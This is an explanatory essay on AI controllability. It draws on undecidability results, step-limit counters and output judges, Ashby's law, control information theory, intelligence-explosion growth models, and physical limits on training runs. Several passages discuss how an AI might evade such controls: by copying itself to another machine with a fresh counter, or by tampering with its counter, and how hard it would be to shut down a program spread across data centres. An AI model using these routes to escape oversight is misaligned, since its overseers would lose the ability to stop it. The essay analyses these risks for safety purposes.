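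He also demands complete safety, which no bridge or aeroplane achieves. He would reply that a bridge can't kill everyone, which is a good reason to accept much less risk from AI but isn't evidence of how large that risk is. His definition also requires more than the ability to stop a machine, because people who switch off a superintelligence no longer benefit from it. A reliable off switch would therefore not solve his problem, but it would refute the popular claim that nobody can stop the system.

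Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers can choose which programs they build. They can start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. There are infinitely many systems of this kind.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered and rejected this reply. They argue that engineers can formally verify only highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence would need far more freedom to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. The second claim may be true, but it is a judgement about what useful AI requires. It does not follow from the theorem, because a machine may be able to run any program without having permission to act on every result.

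Melo and colleagues use this distinction in their main example. A basic neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it always finishes. A separate program, which they call a judge, then tests its answer. If the answer fails, the system sends an approved stock reply instead, so no failing answer can be released, even if nobody understands the network. This makes the system slower and loses some useful answers.

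The guarantee gets weaker when a system runs in a loop. A chatbot produces one token after another until it produces a marker that ends the reply. Since the marker might never come, developers set a maximum length. But an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, can call the chatbot repeatedly, and the length limit on each reply doesn't restrict how many replies it can request. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

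They also suggest making it unattractive for the system to keep running. The system would maximise a score

*U* = *R* − *αe<sup>βt</sup>*,

where *R* is the reward for what it achieves, *t* is how long it has been running, and *α* and *β* set the size and growth of a penalty for time. Suppose that the largest possible reward is 100, *α* is 1, and *β* is 0.1 per hour. After about 46 hours, the penalty exceeds any reward the system could earn. Melo and colleagues have in mind the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods.

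The counter looks more dependable than the penalty because it works whatever the system's goals are, as long as the system can't tamper with it. The penalty works only if the system pursues the score its designers intended, which is one of the things we wanted to check.

Neither method makes a system safe by itself. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes safety decidable in principle but not necessarily quick to check, and that engineers could use the same approach to build a provably harmful system. A program limited to an hour could still send a disastrous message in its first second. It could also start a copy of itself on another computer with a new counter, so the limit would have to cover every machine the system can reach.

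The judge also requires a definition of harm precise enough for a program to test, which Melo and colleagues assume already exists. A judge that examines one answer at a time may miss harm that builds up over many answers. Their paper reinterprets existing theorems and reports no experiments, so it offers engineers a direction rather than a working method for today's largest systems.

### Ashby's law

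Some mathematical results do depend on how much there is to control. One is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and which Ed recalls in *Engineers' Dreams*. Suppose a controller has to respond to different disturbances to keep a system in its desired condition. If two disturbances need different responses, a controller that gives the same response to both will get at least one wrong. The controller therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that require different ones.

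Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the rule as an inequality:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety left in the outcomes. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, as a car's suspension absorbs small bumps before the driver has to react. We can measure variety in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

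For example, imagine a repair service that faces 64 kinds of fault, each needing its own repair, but knows only eight repairs. The faults have six bits of variety and the repairs have three, so at least three bits remain, and the machines can end up in at least eight different conditions, only one of which their owners wanted. If better casings remove one bit by buffering, the minimum falls to four conditions.

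Under the law, the number of responses a controller needs depends on how many disturbances need *different* responses, and this may grow much more slowly than the system. A room holds more than 10<sup>27</sup> air molecules, but a thermostat can control its temperature with two responses, heating on and heating off. Dyson's paraphrase, that a control system must be as complex as whatever it controls, therefore makes the law sound more discouraging than it is. A large company also has more staff and software for controlling its network than a small one.

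Ashby didn't think that size made control hopeless. According to Psych Safety's summary of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the book discusses the "very large system", which people have to regulate without ever knowing it completely. But if each new kind of failure needs its own remedy, and new services create new kinds of failure faster than the owners add remedies, some failures will go uncorrected. This gives the claim about supervision a mathematical basis.

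### What a controller gains by looking

Ashby (1958), in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, connected his law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later found a related limit on control, which concerns *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. A system that is equally likely to be in any of 2<sup>*n*</sup> states has an entropy of *n* bits. Controlling a system usually means reducing its entropy, so that it ends up in one of a few desired states wherever it began.

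A controller can act without looking at the system, which engineers call *open-loop* control, or observe it first and choose an action accordingly, which they call *closed-loop* control. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I.

ΔH<sub>closed</sub> is how far a controller that observes the system can reduce its entropy, and ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the most the controller could reduce it without observing. I is the information the controller gains about the system's state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller reduce the entropy by at most one additional bit.

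A locked room contains 20 lamps, each equally likely to be on or off. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, equally likely combinations, so the entropy is 20 bits. Each lamp has a button outside the room that toggles it on or off. A caretaker wants all the lamps off but can see only five of them through a window, and so learns five bits.

The caretaker can make sure those five are off. For each of the others, pressing the button exchanges one unknown state for another. That leaves 15 bits of uncertainty, or 32,768 equally likely combinations, and every lamp is off in only one of them. Pressing the buttons without observing the lamps doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so ΔH<sub>open</sub> is zero, and the caretaker has already done as well as the theorem allows. To be certain of turning off every lamp with the buttons, the caretaker would have to learn all 20 bits.

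Now suppose the room also has a master switch that cuts its power. The caretaker can pull it without looking through the window, and all the lamps go out. This removes all 20 bits of uncertainty without using any information about which lamps were on. It works because the switch sends every combination to the same state, whereas each pattern of button presses sends different combinations to different states. Touchette and Lloyd call this kind of action "many-to-one" in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, and use a hand brake as an example of a control that works whatever state the system is in.

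With 1,000 lamps and the same window, the caretaker would still learn only five bits, leaving 995 unknown. The caretaker would have no hope of controlling the lamps one by one, but the master switch would work as before. So a system can become too large for anyone to direct in detail and still be easy to turn off.

Looking more often can make up for a small window. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) extends the analysis to repeated observations and finds that each one helps only to the extent that it supplies new information. If the caretaker could move the window to five different lamps each time, four looks would cover 20 lamps and 200 would cover a thousand, but looking at the same five again would add nothing.

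This assumes that the lamps don't change between looks. If the system keeps changing unpredictably, the controller has to keep measuring it. Touchette and Lloyd demonstrated this with a formula that produces each number by multiplying the previous number, *x*, by (1 − *x*) and a constant. With the constant at 3.7825, the numbers vary chaotically, and tiny differences at the start soon become large. In their simulation, a controller slightly adjusted the constant whenever the numbers came near a target of about 0.74. This held them close to the target from step 50 to step 150. When the controller was switched off, the chaos returned at once.

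A system described by a one-line formula can be almost impossible to predict far ahead and still be easy to control. But the controller has to gather information at least as fast as the system produces new uncertainty. Controlling a thousand independent systems of this kind would take about a thousand times as much information at every step, so in this case size does make supervision harder.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that earlier work in this field applied mainly to systems with few variables. It extends the theory to larger chaotic systems and applies it to turbulent flow along a wall, where a controller reduces drag by acting at the wall. The controller doesn't have to control every eddy, because it only needs to reduce drag. Similarly, the owners of a large network may need to control only a few of its effects.

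A master switch for a set of lamps is less useful if some of the lamps have batteries, or if the switch also cuts power to a hospital. Suppose that a harmful program is running in one of 1,024 data centres and nobody knows which. The authorities could stop it by closing all 1,024. With five bits of information about its location, they could narrow the search to 32 centres, and with ten bits they could close just one. Not knowing the location makes shutdown much more disruptive, but not impossible. This calculation doesn't show whether the authorities would accept the disruption or whether they have found every copy.

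The undecidability theorem guarantees that every checker fails to judge some program correctly, but no single program makes every checker fail. For any given program and input, either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is right. We may not know which, but we might find out by studying that program further.

The theorem therefore gives us good reason to disbelieve a company that claims its tool can perfectly sort all possible AI systems into safe and dangerous ones. But it is not evidence that Google's network, or any other particular system, will escape its owners. Showing that would require evidence about the system itself, such as what it can reach and whether its owners can still cut it off. Researchers also have to find out by experiment how many of a stronger model's errors an imperfect checker catches.

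## Growth models: whether more processing sets off an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion requires growth in capability, not just more processing. A billion pocket calculators do a great deal of processing, but none of them becomes more capable. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, the improved ones carry out the next round of improvements, and each round comes faster than the last. Whether this can happen depends on how much each improvement helps to find the next, which economists have begun to estimate.

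The argument comes from Good, whom Dyson had quoted on a large random machine. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed us at every intellectual task could design a better machine than we could, and that one could design a better one still. Good wrote in 1965 that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). The argument doesn't depend on the machine's size, and later defenders haven't changed that. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, expressly declined to assume that faster computers think faster.

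The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Suppose a machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some test, which designs one that scores 5 points higher, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the work has to wait for something the machines can't supply, such as data or computing power.

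### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expressed the speed of improvement as

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

The left side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, *I*, rises. *O* is optimisation power, the effort going into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. Wilks called this "decorative rather than quantitative mathematics". He thought it looked suspiciously like Ohm's law, in which current equals voltage divided by resistance, and he doubted that anyone could track either *O* or *R* as a quantity over time. He liked Bostrom's comparison of recalcitrance to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges are quick, the middle is slow, and the last few pieces are easy again.

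Wilks had a point, because the equation fits almost any outcome. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that *O* rises in proportion to *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If it rises faster than that, progress slows. We can't use the equation to predict which will happen until someone works out, in measurable units, how quickly improvement gets harder.

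### How a feedback loop fizzles or explodes

Eth and Davidson illustrate the alternatives with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows, or "fizzles".

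If the work rises by only half each time, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. No real system could do that, because energy and signal speed are limited. But progress could go a long way before reaching those limits.

Economists describe the same contest with a standard model of research, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI. In a simplified form,

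d*S*/d*t* = *δE*<sup>λ</sup>*S*<sup>1−β</sup>,

where *S* is the level of the software, *E* is the research effort, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a given effort always improves the software by the same percentage, but if β is 1, it improves it by the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

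Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort rises in proportion to *S*, because better software gets more research out of the same machines. Replacing *E* with *S* and dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate proportional to *S*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

*r* = λ/β > 1.

We can read *r* as the number of times the software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles.

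If β is 1, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before when *r* is 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long when *r* is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take just under six years at 1.2 and about twenty years at 0.8. An *r* slightly above 1 leads to an explosion in the model, but in the early years people would see fast progress gradually speed up.

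With β at 1, an *r* of 1.2 also needs a λ above 1, which means researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. Tadepalli's model rules this out. Holding λ at 1 and changing β gives similar figures, 0.89 and 1.19.

Suppose the AI's owner buys ten times as many computers. Research effort rises tenfold and the growth rate rises by a factor of 10<sup>λ</sup>, but *r* stays the same because neither λ nor β has changed. More processing therefore makes an explosion happen sooner if one was coming anyway; otherwise, progress is faster at first but still slows down.

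That faster start could matter a great deal. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, ten times as many computers make progress about six times as fast, and the pace doesn't fall back to its old level until the software is 10,000 times better. Eth and Davidson give another example in which software first doubles in a month and improves about thirtyfold within a year, even though *r* is only 0.7. Overseers could easily fall behind such growth, even though it would eventually slow.

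### Which side of the line

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so economists estimate *r* from the years when people did it, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson report that in image recognition, the best algorithms of 2017 needed one eighteenth as much computing power to run as those of 2012 for the same results, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

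Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4. Tadepalli collects other central estimates: 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. Most of the ranges around these estimates extend both above and below 1.

Tadepalli's own estimate departs from the standard model, which treats research effort as a single quantity. Under that model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same claim about copies of a mediocre AI would be just as implausible. He therefore separates *capability*, here the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

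An intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with the same computers, so each task gets less computing power.

To estimate how fast capability is improving, Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* measured by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Since 2023, it has doubled about every 131 days. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the research that still needs people. The capability return is then 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. This estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder to automate, but a researcher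 may take only a minute to choose between two experiments and still choose better than an AI.

The efficiency return, which corresponds to *r*, is much closer to the threshold of 1. By Tadepalli's figures, the efficiency of AI systems grew about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the uncertain inputs.

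Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence, which is noisy. When he divided the simulations into fifths by how fast efficiency improves, none of the slowest fifth produced an explosion, but 85% of the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten. Laboratories could narrow this gap by publishing better figures on how much computing power their models need for a fixed task.

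### Diminishing returns

The most common objection is that good ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI researchers have also already made some of the easy gains, which can't be repeated. Tadepalli mentions deleting duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

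The growth model and the historical estimates of *r* already account for this objection, since β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out an explosion unless they are severe enough to push *r* below 1. The estimates could still be misleading if the easy ideas run out suddenly, or if the ideas that AI can find run out before the ones that people can.

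Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, take the second possibility seriously. They compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. It strips these quickly, so the harvest looks impressive at first. After that, progress depends on people with ladders until someone builds a taller robot.

Something similar happens when AI can improve only part of a process. Suppose training a model takes two five-hour steps, and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster. The whole job now takes just over five hours, which is nearly twice as fast. Even if AI made that step a million times faster, the job would still take at least five hours. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and anyone who measured only the first few months could mistake it for an explosion.

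### Are there enough computers for the experiments?

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need computing power of their own. Limits on that computing power might stop the software loop even if AI supplied an unlimited number of brilliant researchers. However, better researchers might need fewer experiments.

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. More thinking can make up for scarce computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the scarcity eventually holds back progress. In that case, an explosion would require progress to accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, think this is fairly implausible.

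Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The companies seem to have substituted computing power for researchers, and Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58.

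But as the leading models grew, testing an idea at close to their size took more computing power, and the price of one such test rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support either side of the argument, depending on which measure is used.

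The data are also weak. The companies don't publish what they spend on experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of what they spent on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if it had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu admit that if it changed a lot, the estimate for large experiments "could be badly wrong".

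Eth and Davidson think AI could find ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same computers could perform more of them as the software improved. Researchers can also test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the computing power for one full-size experiment can run a thousand small ones.

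Both replies have limits. Whitfill and Wu observe that an algorithm that reduces the computing power needed for experiments also lets the company train a more powerful model on its existing machines, so the number of experiments it can run at the scale of its best model stays the same. Small tests may also miss improvements that matter mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that improvements in algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. If this continues, software progress could stall when the supply of computers stops growing, because the next good idea would work only at a scale that existing computers couldn't reach. However, companies may have found so many ideas that suit large models because they were building large models. Researchers who couldn't get more computers might look for ideas that don't need them.

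### What the 2026 measurements show

People disagree about whether AI is already improving itself partly because they define *recursive self-improvement* differently. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research, and others only for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. By the loosest definition, it has certainly begun. Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of computers and human researchers stopped growing.

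They conclude that, for now, more processing probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year recently. A tripling in efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For the loop between better models and more research to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, or increase it by about 15% per point.

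Cunningham and colleagues then compared two of Anthropic's Claude models whose scores differ by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive by 2026, whereas studies at the start of the period hadn't clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, seven points would less than double research effort.

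The true figure may well be lower, since people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them and writing code is only part of research. But it appears to be rising, and an average over 16 points can hide a recent surge. In the METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

This is compatible with Tadepalli's estimate, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself today could still be on course to become self-sustaining. Tadepalli asks where past trends would eventually lead if automation continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI is helping now.

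Other measurements show that AI companies are relying on AI much more, but they are weaker evidence of how fast progress is. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth paying for, but we can't tell from spending alone what the research produced.

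According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers divided the company's model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. The company published only the combined results, not the task list or individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them. Automating a substantial share of the work may also speed it up less than we would expect. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only a third faster.

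METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where progress is easy to measure. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The contest may be unusually hard for newcomers because people had already searched so thoroughly for improvements, but a self-improving AI would eventually face the same difficulty with its own software.

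### Where size comes in

More processing matters mainly because it allows more experiments and more copies of AI researchers. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of leading AI companies will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two as AI researchers join the human ones. A workforce a hundred times larger would work a hundred times as fast only if its members avoided duplicating one another's work. If λ were 0.5, it would work ten times as fast, provided it had enough computers for its experiments.

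The software loop uses a fixed stock of computers, but *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two wider loops. AI could also design better chips, and eventually it could help to manufacture them. The added processing power would make AI more capable, which would lead to further growth in processing power. Cunningham and colleagues add that revenue can create a similar loop if better AI earns more and its owners spend the earnings on computers and data. This could cause an explosion where the software loop alone would fizzle out, because the stock of computers would no longer be fixed. At present, though, the largest AI companies get most of their funding from outside investors, whose willingness to invest depends on what they expect AI to earn.

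People have more chances to interrupt the wider loops, because factories take time to build and a data centre needs a site, a power supply and often the consent of its neighbours. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software explosion needs the least growth in size and is the hardest to interrupt, because it could take place inside one company, on computers it already owned. Eth and Davidson warn that regulators who track only hardware might not notice it.

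An intelligence explosion would give people less time to find and correct mistakes, but it would not by itself make AI uncontrollable. The AI would still need goals that conflict with ours and an opportunity to pursue them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of losing control, and that securing and monitoring such systems would become much more important.

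A huge search service has no such loop by default. Answering ten times as many searches takes more computers, but it doesn't redesign the search engine. The service does collect data on what people click, which can improve its results, and it may earn money that its owner can spend on research. But better results don't make the engine any better at designing search engines.

Someone has to build the missing connection by giving AI the job of improving AI and then using its discoveries. Google has begun to do this in another part of the company. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that runs on language models and found better algorithms for training such models. The new algorithms cut training time by 1%.

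## Physical calculations: how large and fast a single system can be

An AI that improved its own software would still run on physical machines. Its signals would take time to travel, and its chips would need electricity and cooling. We can estimate how much these limits matter for a very large system, starting by comparing its processing speed with a brain's.

### Processing speed and the brain

One measure of processing speed is FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One method estimates how much arithmetic it would take to imitate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. Another starts with the arithmetic computers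 use to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound.

Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. He found estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible, and thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. He warned that the science is far from settled.

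Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can theoretically perform 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. The table shows how many brains' worth of processing that is for one chip and for a cluster of 200,000.

| FLOP per second needed to match a brain | One H100 | 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 200 brains | 40 million brains |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 brains | 400,000 brains |
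| 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.02 brains | 4,000 brains |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.000002 brains | 0.4 brains |

On most of these estimates, the cluster far exceeds a brain in computing speed, but that doesn't make it a mind. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, 400 times the central estimate for a brain. It ran scientific simulations and showed no sign of having goals of its own.

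Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. The same computer can forecast the weather or run a chatbot, depending on its software. Finding the right software can also take far more computation than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10<sup>19</sup>, a billion times as many.

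He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain whose connection strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

The combined speed of 200,000 chips is an even weaker indication of whether they can work as one system. To act as a single mind, the parts of a system have to exchange information, which takes longer the farther apart they are.

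### How long signals take

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. Opposite sides of the Earth are 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface, so a signal between them takes about 100 milliseconds, and a reply takes another 100. Two computers on opposite sides can therefore complete at most five exchanges a second. A chip with a two-gigahertz clock performs two billion steps a second, so it performs 200 million in the time a signal takes to reach the other side.

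Better cables can't remove this delay, which engineers call *latency*. Even in a vacuum, light would take 42 milliseconds to travel straight through the centre of the Earth to the other side.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compared systems by dividing the time a signal takes to cross each system by the time the system takes to perform one step. A signal in the brain travels about ten centimetres at 100 metres a second, which takes a millisecond. A nerve cell's cycle takes about as long, so the ratio is around 1. Sandberg got a ratio of about 3 for the internet, which makes it look almost as tightly connected as a brain.

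But his figures for the internet imply a step of about a millisecond. With a step of half a nanosecond and a crossing time of 100 milliseconds, the ratio is 200 million. The brain's ratio also depends on what we count. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives delays of up to 100 milliseconds within the brain and at most about 100 nerve signals a second, which would make the ratio as high as 10.

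A chip's step may be the wrong unit for measuring thought, since an LLM needs a vast number of steps to produce one token. If a model produces a token every 20 milliseconds, a signal takes about five tokens' time to reach the other side of the world, which is a short delay. A worldwide system can work well if its parts do a lot of processing between messages, but not if they depend on one another at every step.

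Sandberg calculated that a mind like ours, running at normal speed, could be up to 30,000 kilometres across before signal delays slowed it down. The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and light can travel 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds. The Earth is less than 13,000 kilometres across, so signal delays don't rule out a planet-sized mind that thinks at our pace.

A faster mind has to be smaller. A mind that works a thousand times as fast as ours can be at most 30 kilometres across, and one that works a million times as fast, like the prisoner in Vinge's example, has to fit within 30 metres. A god-like mind could therefore cover the planet or think as a unit a million times faster than people, but not both.

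The parts of a worldwide mind could still think quickly. Sandberg pointed out that much of the brain's fast processing happens in low-level systems, while slower, higher-level systems step in to regulate them. He suggested that a much larger mind could have more such levels. A worldwide mind might resemble a company whose branches handle most problems themselves and refer only a few to head office. The top level would be slow, but each message it sent could contain the results of an enormous amount of processing.

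### Amdahl's law

A job that has to happen in a fixed order is hard to speed up even when the machines are in the same room. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed this out in 1967. If a fraction *s* of a job can't be divided, *N* machines can do the job at most

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

times as fast as one machine.

Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and one of those hours consists of steps that must run one after another. A hundred machines can share the other 99 hours, so the job takes 1.99 hours, about 50 times as fast. With a thousand machines it takes about 1.1 hours, or 91 times as fast. With a million it still takes just over an hour. The one hour of serial work limits the speed-up to 100 times, however many machines share the rest.

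Amdahl's law applies to one job of a fixed size. A million machines can still do a million separate jobs, which is closer to what a search service does. One person's search rarely has to wait for the result of another's, so the service can keep growing by adding machines. The law is a much bigger problem for a system that is meant to focus all its processing on a single line of thought.

### The largest training run

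Training an LLM is a single job with a long serial part. It adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, in a series of updates, each starting from the result of the last. Within an update, data must pass through the model's layers in order and then back. Extra chips can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount, more text hardly improves the update.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used this to estimate the largest training run that could finish in three months. We can follow their calculation for a model with 100 blocks of layers:

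1. Each block requires two large multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so one update requires 400 in a row.
2. Each multiplication takes at least nine microseconds, including communication between chips. An update therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months is long enough for about two billion updates. With four million tokens in each, the run can process about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens.
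4. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens for each parameter, which gives a model with about 430 trillion parameters.
5. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the whole run takes about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

Under these assumptions, adding more chips would not make a larger run possible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this a "latency wall". They estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs would reach it in about seven years if growth continued at the same rate.

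Chips would start wasting time much sooner, in runs of about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, because moving data takes time. An H100 can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory, so it has to perform about 300 multiply-and-add operations for every byte it fetches to stay busy. When more chips share a job, each gets a smaller piece and does less work with each byte, and more data has to travel between chips. At the growth rate of 2024, the largest runs would reach this point in about three years.

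Both limits could rise considerably. The latency wall depends on the square of several quantities, including the delay, so halving the delay would quadruple the largest possible run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections might allow runs at most 100 times larger with technology similar to today's. Changes in training methods could help more. If each update could make good use of much more text as models grew, efficient runs might reach 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, although they consider this rather optimistic.

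Money may run out before a training run reaches these physical limits. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars. The calculation of those limits also leaves out chip failures, and a very different kind of AI might have different limits.

We can use the same method to calculate the effect of longer distances, which increase the delay. If each of the 400 multiplications required a signal to cross to the opposite side of the Earth, one update would take 40 seconds. The largest three-month run would then be only about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

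A more sensible design would keep a complete copy of the model at each site and exchange the results once per update. Each update would then need only one 200-millisecond round trip, and latency would limit a run to about 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Sending so much data so often would be a bigger difficulty than latency.

### Training across distant sites

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in ordinary training, chips have to update one another several times a second. A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", makes these exchanges less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the changes in its parameters. The system averages the changes and updates every copy before training continues. Communicating every 100 steps instead of every step reduces the number of exchanges to a hundredth.

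The original method still made every site wait for the slowest. Google researchers removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program combines the changes from the sites that have reported, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down can rejoin later and catch up.

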